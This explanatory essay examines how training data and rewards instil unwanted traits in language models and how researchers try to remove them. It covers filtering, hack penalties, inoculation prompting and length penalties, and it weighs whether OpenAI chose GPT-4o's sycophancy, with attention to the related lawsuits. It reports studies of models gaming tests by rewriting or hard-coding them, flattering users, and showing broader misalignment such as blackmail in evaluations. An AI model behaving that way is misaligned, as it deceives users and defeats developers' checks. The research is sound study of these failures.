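| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap their labels | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The pairs in the top 8% of the ranking evidently caused much of the trait. Ranking by a judge model or by training gradients worked less well at this scale, although both did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. The internal fingerprint was also far cheaper, at about $30 for the whole dataset compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. The most effective change was based on which models had written the answers rather than on finding individual examples. The choice of those models also mattered a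 great deal for Olmo 3's sycophancy.

The next table sets out how far each kind of evidence goes.

| Evidence | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward scores with and without creature words | Correlation | Whether a model trained without the reward would have the habit |
| TURF's matches between prompts and responses | Correlation | Whether the model learned the pattern that TURF found |
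| Feature contrasts in Dolci | Prediction | Whether the flagged pairs caused the change |
| Retraining without the false-invention questions | Causation | How the effect changes in later training stages |
| Reversing the labels in Olmo 3's preference pairs | Causation | Whether the effect is as large in much bigger models |
| Retraining OLMo 2 without the flagged pairs | Causation | Where the remaining 37% of the trait comes from |

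All the causal results come from open models. Leon Bergen, one of Bhalla's co-authors, told Ai2 that a fully reproducible recipe let the team change one component and measure the effect without guessing which parts contributed. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-5.5. OpenAI could, but a full retraining run is expensive if its only purpose is to find the exact source of the goblin trait.

### When removing the suspect data changes nothing

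Retraining without the suspected component is easy to interpret when the trait disappears. If the trait stays, the component may not carry it, or something else in the recipe may be able to produce the trait without that component.

Blank and colleagues ran into this when they applied Goodfire's ranking method to sycophancy. They removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs from Olmo 3's preference data, and the model was as sycophantic as before. Reversing the labels had already shown that the pairs as a whole were responsible, but nearly every pair contributed a little, so no small group accounted for the trait. About 75,000 pairs chosen at random from the two-writer data produced the full effect, so well over half of the dataset could be removed without changing the result.

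Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same difficulty with other behaviours. They ran a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, using 25,000 examples and training only a small set of added weights. They looked for the data behind seven traits, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each trait, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. Except for refusals of harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

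Removing data associated with a trait sometimes failed to reduce the trait. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model validate feelings any less. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

The ranking methods could find a concentrated source when there was one, so the failure was not due to the methods themselves. Rosser and Lee also trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random only lowered this rate to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that a judge model ranked highest, nearly all of them financial, lowered it to zero.

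Rosser and Lee think most of the seven traits were already present before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They found that training on coding problems alone also produced most of the traits. Olmo 3's recipe makes this explanation plausible, since it uses Tülu 3 data in both midtraining and post-training. Removing an example from post-training does not remove what the model learned from similar examples in midtraining. However, the experiment was small, and in a full-scale run the traits might depend more on the fine-tuning data.

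Similarly, when Bhalla and colleagues filtered the fan fiction pairs out of the preference data, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then searched the supervised fine-tuning data and found many more of these stories there.

Removing one component at a time can miss the source of a trait when either of two components is enough to produce it, because the trait remains whichever one is removed. Geneticists face the same problem when they disable a gene and see no effect because another gene does the same job. The remedy is to remove both components together, and also to add each one to a recipe that lacks the trait. Rosser and Lee used the addition test for refusal, which did not emerge in their model trained only on code. When they added the examples their methods had linked to refusal, the model began to refuse.

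Separating the two possible causes of the goblin habit would take four training runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing the Nerdy reward and the creature-filled fine-tuning data. If the data alone could sustain the habit, removing only the reward would still leave a model that mentioned goblins, and OpenAI might have concluded that the reward had nothing to do with them. OpenAI removed both, which was the surer way to end the habit, but if the next model stopped mentioning goblins, OpenAI would not know which of the two had sustained it.

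## Can a trait be removed while the capability gain stays?

Removing a trait while keeping the capability gain is mainly a way to fix the model, but it also tests why the training component carried the trait. If the trait is gone and the gain remains, the two were linked without sharing a cause. If every attempt reduces capability, a shared cause becomes more likely, but this conclusion is weaker because a better method might remove the trait without the damage.

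Testing whether a trait can be removed without losing the capability gain requires measuring both. OpenAI removed the goblin reward as a remedy, but it published no comparison of models trained with and without the reward, so the removal was not a test of this.

### One trait, five methods

The Countdown-Code experiments show how much the choice of method matters. Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from hacking, which it had begun to do after fine-tuning on a few hacked solutions, and tracked how often it really solved the puzzle.

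| Method | Hacking | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacked solutions before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest of all |
| Penalise hacks in the reward | Below 20% | Recover and keep improving |
| Request hacks during training only | Below 20% without the request | Fall early, then partly recover |
| Add a mild warning not to edit the test | Below 20% | Settle near 40% |
| Add a strict warning | Below 20% | Fall to zero |

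Filtering the data removed only the few hacked solutions and left the model better at the puzzle than any other method did. This shows that hacking and puzzle-solving did not share a cause, though someone who had tried only the strict warning might have thought they did, because it made both disappear.

Filtering was easy here because the researchers could check every solution exactly and had to do so only once, before training. Filtering often fails when a trait is harder to recognise or when many examples each contribute a little to it, as Rosser and Lee found.

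Penalizing hacks requires a detector that works throughout training. In Countdown-Code, every hack changes one of the files, so a program can detect hacks by comparing the files before and after. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a hack earned 1 − *p*. The penalty *p* was set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and larger penalties worked better.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why. In the earlier example of eight attempts (two honest solutions, one hack and five failures), the hack has a weight of +1.29 without a penalty, ignoring the small reward for formatting. With *p* = 0.25 its weight is +0.90, and with *p* = 0.75 it is −0.07, so training begins to discourage it. But if the hack is the only attempt that passes, its weight is +2.65 at all three settings, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the hack's reward and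 cancels the penalty. A partial penalty can therefore work on tasks the model sometimes solves, but it does nothing on tasks the model can only hack.

The penalty also reduced hacking on other tasks. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy relies on the same idea, but a program cannot detect flattery by checking for altered files.

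Repairing the grader is more thorough because it removes the reward for hacking entirely. Khalifa and colleagues recommend letting the model edit its solution but not the test. But a repair can't undo a tendency the model has already learned from earlier data.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the third method in the table, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. For example, if a dataset contains programs with hard-coded answers, the developer adds an instruction to hard-code answers to each prompt. The model can then produce these programs by following the instruction, so training is less likely to change how it behaves without the instruction. Ideally, the model hard-codes answers only when told to, and learns everything else in the data as usual.

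Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, and both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues report that the best instructions tend to be those that strongly bring out the behaviour before training. Small changes in wording can matter. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, instructions that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of the wider bad behaviour this can cause, while instructions that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

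In Countdown-Code, the added text told the model that it could rewrite the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then hacked almost 100% of the time in training, but almost never once the text was removed. However, a model that passes every puzzle by rewriting the test gets no practice at solving them. If all eight attempts in a group pass, GRPO also gives each a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. This may be why correct solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered.

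Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated a different benefit of inoculation. Learning to reward hack can make a model more broadly misaligned, so that it acts against its developers' intentions in unrelated situations. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. They then tested the model in automated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and gave it chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

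Each condition had five runs. By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time, and those trained without inoculation also became more misaligned. Those given an instruction that described hacking as acceptable in this setting behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack, so inoculation prevented the wider misalignment but not the hacking. The experiment does not show whether inoculation preserves a gain in coding ability, and models can learn little about coding from problems with wrong tests.

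Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it was more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without seeing the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents. A model's stated view of a trait is evidently a poor guide to how later training will affect the model.

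Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. However, Jose and Stastny, who borrowed their misalignment tests from Golechha and colleagues, note that Golechha's team had found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it trained.

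### Is the trait gone, or only waiting for its prompt?

Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from the change of prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that if the training prompts contain any fixed text, everything the model learns can become tied to that text, including traits the developer wants. They tested this with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In five of seven setups, training with an irrelevant prompt and testing without it weakened some traits. A sixth setup gave inconclusive results. The seventh taught a model to write in Spanish and in capitals, and irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait.

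In one experiment, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was being playful. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both. When the researchers used thousands of different wordings of the instruction, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. In most other setups, varying the wording brought back much more of the unwanted trait.

This complicates separation as a test. A trait or a capability may seem to have gone when the model has only learned to show it after a particular prompt. If the capability seems to have gone along with the trait, mere linkage would look like a shared cause. Riché and Warncke ran only one seed per data point and could not say how much of the effect comes from the change of prompt. They still believe that inoculation, when it works well, mostly does what its inventors intended.

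In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that return in particular contexts. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions, and one way to reduce this is to mix in harmless data. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions. When told in the system prompt to answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code data, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code lowered the rate with the coding prompt to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it.

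Inoculation had the same weakness. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", in most runs it almost never did so without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when that instruction was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked far better, and the persona returned only when the system prompt used very similar wording.

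These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's experience. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues point out that those tests did not include the training prompt. Anthropic's models also learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and both may help. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, instead of another model's, lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from about 22% to 12%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on another model's answers with the reasoning included, and 6.3% with the reasoning removed. But all these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows how often the trait would return after full reinforcement learning.

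Africa and Holmes tried to stop the unwanted trait from returning by making the inoculation prompt impossible to type. They taught a model a new token that stands for the trait, used it alone as the inoculation prompt, and removed the token before release. They compared this with an English prompt and with deletion, which directs what the model learns from flagged examples into extra parameters and then discards them. The next table shows results for OLMo 3.1 32B on programming problems, averaged over three seeds.

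| Method | Hard-coding without a request | Hard-coding on request | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 5.6% | 72.5% | 56.4% |
| Removable token | 5.6% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Deletion | 4.7% | 5.0% | 49.9% |

Without any of these methods, the model hard-coded 87.1% of the time even when nobody asked it to. The two kinds of inoculation look identical unless a user requests the behaviour in English. The token appears to hide the trait rather than remove it. On related tasks that taught bad advice, an attacker with access to the model's weights could bring part of the trait back with strange prompts in two of the three models tested.

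The results of deletion are harder to interpret. Deleting the flagged examples lowered OLMo's rate of correct code by about six points and Gemma's by about 31. Hard-coding and good programming might share a cause, or each flagged example may also teach some useful programming, which deletion removes along with the trait. A method that discarded less would help decide between these explanations.

None of this worked well for sycophancy. With the English prompt, Qwen endorsed a user's wrong answer about 20% of the time, down from about 30%, while the token hardly helped. Neither reduced the rate for OLMo.

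### When a shorter answer is a more confident one

A penalty can reduce one trait while strengthening another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a standard reward model for 600 steps, subtracting *λ* points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran four seeds for each of three values of *λ*.

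| Measure | Before training | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

At the penalty's strongest setting, answers became 17% shorter and accuracy on MMLU held steady, but the model got far more open questions wrong while reporting slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a less reliable sign of correctness. The chance that it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

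Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift in what training exploits. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and expressions of doubt make answers longer. Once training penalises length, dropping the doubts is an easy way to increase the reward.

This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the additional mistakes. The penalty may have been too strong, or length may have been tied to something useful. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at *λ* = 8 is also wide, from 29% to 52%, although even the top of that range is below the result without a penalty.

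The outcome may also depend on the form of the penalty. GR³, which rescales the reward instead of subtracting from it, kept the gains in Li and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not measure confidence.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, but it is also associated with length. They examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user in some settings.

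### Why a benchmark can miss the substitution

Developers often check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. This can show that the reward no longer depends on answer length, but not what a language model will do when it trains on the corrected reward, because training changes which answers the language model gives.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified model, in which the reward is the sum of an answer's length, its confidence and its true quality. Suppose these three features follow bell-shaped distributions with a variance of 1, and set the strength of the KL penalty to 1. Taking length out of the reward then changes the average of each other feature by

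$$\Delta = -\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{feature})$$

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. This is correlated selection, as before, but in reverse. The table shows the formula's results for four starting models, using slightly different numbers from those in the proof.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
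|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model gets the same audit result in all four cases, because the audit never uses the starting models' answers. Adding more fixed questions doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in the audit.

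The proof shows that audits can fail, but not how often they do. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites, reward models' accuracy on a popular benchmark correlated at 0.61 with how well they worked in PPO training. Audits are therefore informative, but not enough to certify that a correction worked.

A published method for removing length bias can reverse the bias instead. Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to five reward models. Across all the answers in one benchmark, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of them favoured shorter answers more strongly than they had previously favoured longer ones.

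The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering quality. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those cases came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others measured models after optimisation and found an improvement, but did not track enough other traits. The remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed in the resulting models. Most of these methods may work well, but the published results are not enough to tell.

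### A protocol for testing separation

A fair test compares three recipes: one without the carrier component, one with it, and one with both the component and the method for removing the trait. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are their capability scores, the share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{C_3 - C_1}{C_2 - C_1}$$

If the scores were 60, 66 and 65, for example, five sixths of the gain would survive. The same comparison for the trait shows how much of it the method removed. The following steps combine Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with precautions drawn from the other experiments.

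1. Train every recipe with several seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about eight runs of each recipe before a 1-point loss reaches twice its standard error. A 2-point loss needs only two runs of each.
2. Measure capability before and after training in more than one way. In the length experiment, multiple-choice questions alone would have missed the damage.
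3. Measure several traits besides the target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A good result rules out substitution only among the traits on the list.
4. Score fresh answers from the newly trained model. If a full run is too expensive, a short one or best-of-N sampling with the corrected reward gives an early indication. The researchers recommend trying at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
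5. Repeat the tests with prompts that resemble the training data. For inoculation, these should include the training instruction, reworded versions of it and its opposite. A further model trained with an irrelevant instruction helps to show how much of the effect comes from the change of prompt.
6. If capability falls, try weaker versions of the same correction. When a weaker version improves the model, the original was too strong. When no strength does, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the trait. A shared cause is then a reasonable suspicion, and a different method, such as filtering the data instead of penalising the reward, is the next thing to try.

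## Does keeping a trait mean that the developer selected it?

If a developer keeps a trait it could remove, critics may conclude that the developer selected it. This could mean that the developer picked a model that happened to have the trait, that the trait helped the model get picked, or that the people who picked the model wanted the trait. Evidence for one of these claims is often not enough to establish the next.

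### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober explained the difference between the first two claims in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, using his son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and those balls happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, but selection only for smallness, because size alone determines whether a ball reaches the bottom.

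In biology, selection for a trait requires the trait itself to raise fitness. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, points out that we can swap one description of the same thing for another when we talk about "selection of", but not when we talk about "selection for". If the small balls in a set are also the green ones, selecting the small balls means selecting the green ones, even if color played no part in the choice. OpenAI likewise selected a flatterer when it selected HH, a version of GPT-4o that was a flatterer, but this does not show that flattery helped HH get selected.

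Some traits always occur together. Every heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise. In their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there can't be selection for just one of two such traits, partly because natural selection has no mind and so can't prefer one. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that "selection for" describes a cause, and causes don't need a mind. Biologists could in principle stop a heart from pumping while leaving the noise, then muffle the noise while leaving the pumping, and see which change harms the animal. They can test two genes that always occur together in a similar way, by disabling the first, then the second, then both.

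Developers have minds, so we can also ask what they wanted. But Sober's causal question comes first, and the wording of a metric doesn't settle it. A company might say that it selected for return visits and not for flattery. If flattery helped bring users back, the company selected for both, just as rewarding correct answers in the hint experiment also selected for copying hints.

### Plausible stories about purpose

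In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked the habit of assuming a purpose for every trait. They begin with the cathedral of St Mark's in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces called spandrels. At St Mark's, each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. The artists fitted the design to these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

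Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of treating organisms the way this visitor treats the cathedral. These biologists divided an animal into traits, thought of a use for each one and accepted the first plausible story. If the story failed, they looked for another of the same kind.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away. Before the female laid her eggs, the returning male attacked the stuffed bird and, to a lesser extent, his mate. On two later visits, after the eggs were laid, he attacked much less. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. But each male saw the same stuffed bird three times, so he may have learned that it was a dummy. Gould and Lewontin suggested showing a male the dummy for the first time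 after the eggs were laid. Other researchers repeated the work with a related species and found that the males never attacked their mates. These researchers then proposed a new adaptive story that covered both results.

The main reply to Gould and Lewontin is that adaptive hypotheses can be tested, so the fault lies with biologists who don't test them. Gould and Lewontin themselves suggested such a test for the bluebirds, and Andersson ran one on widowbirds' tails. By-product explanations also need testing because they are just as easy to invent. Other biologists objected to the style of argument in Gould and Lewontin's paper. Queller (1995) parodied its title in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, which he called a critique of a "rhetorical programme".

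Stories about AI companies' motives can be equally hard to refute. Someone can say that a company made its chatbot flatter people to keep them talking longer, or that another company made its chatbot blunt because it feared lawsuits. The claim that a trait was an accident can also fit nearly any outcome. Neither kind of explanation is of much use until someone works out which outcomes it rules out.

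Gould and Lewontin also distinguish a trait's current use from its origin. A tyrannosaur may have used its tiny front legs for something, but that use would not explain why they became so small. Likewise, evidence that flattery keeps users coming back does not show that a developer introduced it for that purpose. Flattery could instead have begun as a by-product of preference data and remained because a product team likes its effect on return visits.

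### The case for a deliberate choice

The strongest argument that OpenAI chose sycophancy to hold users' attention relies on a series of decisions and doesn't require a memo asking for more flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success under Nick Turley. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. By March, Sam Altman was receiving emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before.

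In April OpenAI released HH despite its tone team's warning, then went back to GG, which was also sycophantic. In October it gave GPT-5 a warmer tone because users missed the old one, and Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure. Together, these decisions are what we would expect from a company that had learned what kind of personality brings people back and was reluctant to give it up, though each could have an innocent explanation.

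OpenAI's explanation for releasing HH overlaps with this argument. Georgetown Law quotes the company as saying it launched the update because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". If those signals included return visits, OpenAI and its critics are describing the same decision. They disagree about whether the staff who made that decision understood that flattery was producing part of the signal.

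### The case for a by-product

The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted a more useful chatbot and unintentionally made it flattering. It had a good reason to train on user ratings, and its published rules discouraged sycophancy. Georgetown Law reports that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. She was describing a mistake in execution, although she had an interest in describing it that way.

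Sycophancy also appears where the engagement motive is weak or absent. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models for researchers, had no daily user target for Olmo 3. Preference tuning still made the model much more likely to abandon correct answers, because of which models had written the training answers. So a model's sycophancy does not by itself show that its developer was pursuing engagement.

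This explains well how flattery can enter a model, but it explains the release of HH less convincingly. By then some employees had noticed the flattery, and the company had to weigh their judgment against the user trials. Once someone has pointed out a by-product of training, keeping it can be a deliberate choice.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ in what they predict about a company's records, its experiments and its later behaviour.

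| Evidence | Chosen to hold attention | By-product |
|---|---|---|
| Internal metrics | Staff compare flattery or warmth with return visits and use the result | Staff track return visits and skills, but nobody examines what flattery contributes |
| Ablations (new runs without a suspected component) | Staff reject an equally capable version without flattery because fewer users return | Staff accept such a version, even if slightly fewer users return |
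| Behaviour after discovery | Efforts to remove flattery stop or reverse when usage falls | Efforts continue until a version keeps the skills without the flattery |

An ablation on its own can answer only Sober's causal question. Suppose a company could build four versions of a chatbot and measure what share of trial users came back the next day. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary tone | Flattering tone |
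|---|---|---|
| Old skills | 50% | 51% |
| New skills | 52% | 53% |

A company that tests only the old model against the new flattering one sees a rise from 50% to 53% and can't tell what caused it. Testing the other two versions shows that the new skills added two points and the flattery added one, so selection favored both. Whether the flattery changed the decision depends on the rival candidate's score. The new skills alone would have beaten a rival at 51.5% but lost to one at 52.5%.

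These numbers don't show what the company wanted, but its choice of which version to release makes that clearer, provided the people in charge have seen the whole table. If they release the version at 52%, they have given up a point to avoid flattery, whereas releasing the one at 53% means they have chosen flattery as a way to get the extra point, whatever their published rules say.

The public record contains only part of this evidence. Georgetown Law lists what is missing, including who approved the April update, which thresholds it had to meet, how its results compared with those of earlier models, and what internal reports of sycophantic behaviour existed. Such records could show whether anyone had connected the flattery with the return visits.

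OpenAI's behaviour after the release is hard to interpret. It withdrew HH within days, which fits the by-product explanation, but a company that had chosen flattery on purpose would probably also have withdrawn it once the public started mocking it. The warmer tone of October 2025 fits the engagement explanation better, but a chatbot can be friendly and still tell users that they are wrong. A better test for sycophancy would be whether GPT-5 challenged false claims less often after the change.

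Keeping a trait is usually weak evidence that the developer chose it deliberately, because a developer who only wants the skills that come with the trait may well keep it too. Suppose a company that wants flattery would keep it 95% of the time, and a company that only wants the accompanying skills would keep it 80% of the time. If the two were equally likely to begin with, keeping the flattery raises the probability of a deliberate choice from 50% to just 54%. The evidence can be much stronger when an equally capable version without the flattery is ready to release. If the first company would then keep the flattery 90% of the time and the second only 10%, keeping it raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

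These percentages are invented too, but they show why it matters, when inferring a developer's motive, whether the trait could be separated from the gains. In April 2025, OpenAI had no version with GG's gains and none of its sycophancy, so we can't infer much about whether OpenAI liked the sycophancy from its decision to restore GG.

### What the developer knew

Responsibility also depends on what the developer knew. A kept trait can be in any of four situations.

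| Situation | Example | State of mind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the trait | Sycophancy in Olmo 3 | Unaware, and possibly careless |
| The developer found it after release | ChatGPT's goblins | Unaware at first, but aware when choosing what to do next |
| The developer knew and accepted it for the sake of a gain | The return to GG | Foresaw the trait without necessarily wanting it |
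| The metric itself favoured it | User ratings and return visits for HH | Anything from unaware to fully intentional |

The last row describes a cause, while the others describe what the developer knew, so one model can belong in two rows. HH belongs in at least two. Its flattery probably raised its scores on the metrics, and no formal test measured the flattery, but some employees noticed it. It is unclear what a company "knew" when one team's worry doesn't reach the people who approve the release, or reaches them as a vague complaint about tone.

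Philosophers have long argued about whether foreseeing a bad effect is as serious as intending it. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it may be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of something good enough to justify it, but not as a means to that good. The usual example compares two bomber pilots in a just war. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

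Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives a way to tell the two apart. Someone who intends an effect will adjust their plans to make sure it happens. If the civilians left the area, the second pilot would have to find them or change the plan, while the first could carry on. The same test applies to a chatbot. OpenAI would still have had the gains it was trying to protect if GG had lost its flattery and kept its mathematics. If HH had lost its flattery and users had returned less often, a company relying on flattery would have looked for a way to bring it back.

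In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick rejected the distinction for moral and legal purposes and proposed counting as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. On his view, a company can't escape responsibility for a known trait by saying that it only wanted the mathematical ability. Even those who accept double effect would ask whether the gain was worth the harm and whether there was a less harmful way to get it. For GG, the answer could change quickly, because restoring it for a few days while engineers worked on a better version is easier to defend than leaving it in place for months.

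Negligence requires neither intention nor actual foresight. It means taking less care than a reasonable person would. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

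$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a test for sycophancy costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of preventing a release that would do $20 million of damage. The expected saving is $400,000, so skipping the test would be negligent. The earlier calculation of when a trait-free version is worth building is similar, but Hand's loss includes harm to other people, which a developer may leave out of its own accounts.

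By this standard, an unmeasured trait is not automatically the result of negligence. Nobody had much reason to test a chatbot for goblins, and the likely harm was tiny. Sycophancy in 2025 was different because Sharma and colleagues had published tests for it in 2023 and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk. Testing for it would have taken little effort, so the lack of a test is hard to excuse even if nobody at the company wanted a flattering model.

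### How the lawsuits describe the choice

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over ChatGPT make claims at several of these levels. Fortune (2025) reported on a group of suits filed that November in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege foresight, saying that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations behind the suits, describes one of the deaths as among the "foreseeable consequences" of releasing inadequately tested products. This wording is closer to negligence, since a consequence can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it.

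The lawyers also allege intent. When they asked for the California cases to be handled together, they argued that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent. The features they listed included a memory for personal details, humanlike mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". OpenAI supported the request, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which covers twelve cases. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

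On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of deception for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement, but they might be able to prove that the safety claims were false without proving that motive.

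Intention may matter less in the product liability cases than people in the public debate suggest. Under California law, a plaintiff can win a claim for defective design without showing that the manufacturer meant to cause harm or was careless. Under one legal test, courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Evidence that a developer could have removed sycophancy and kept the capability gain would be directly relevant to that test.

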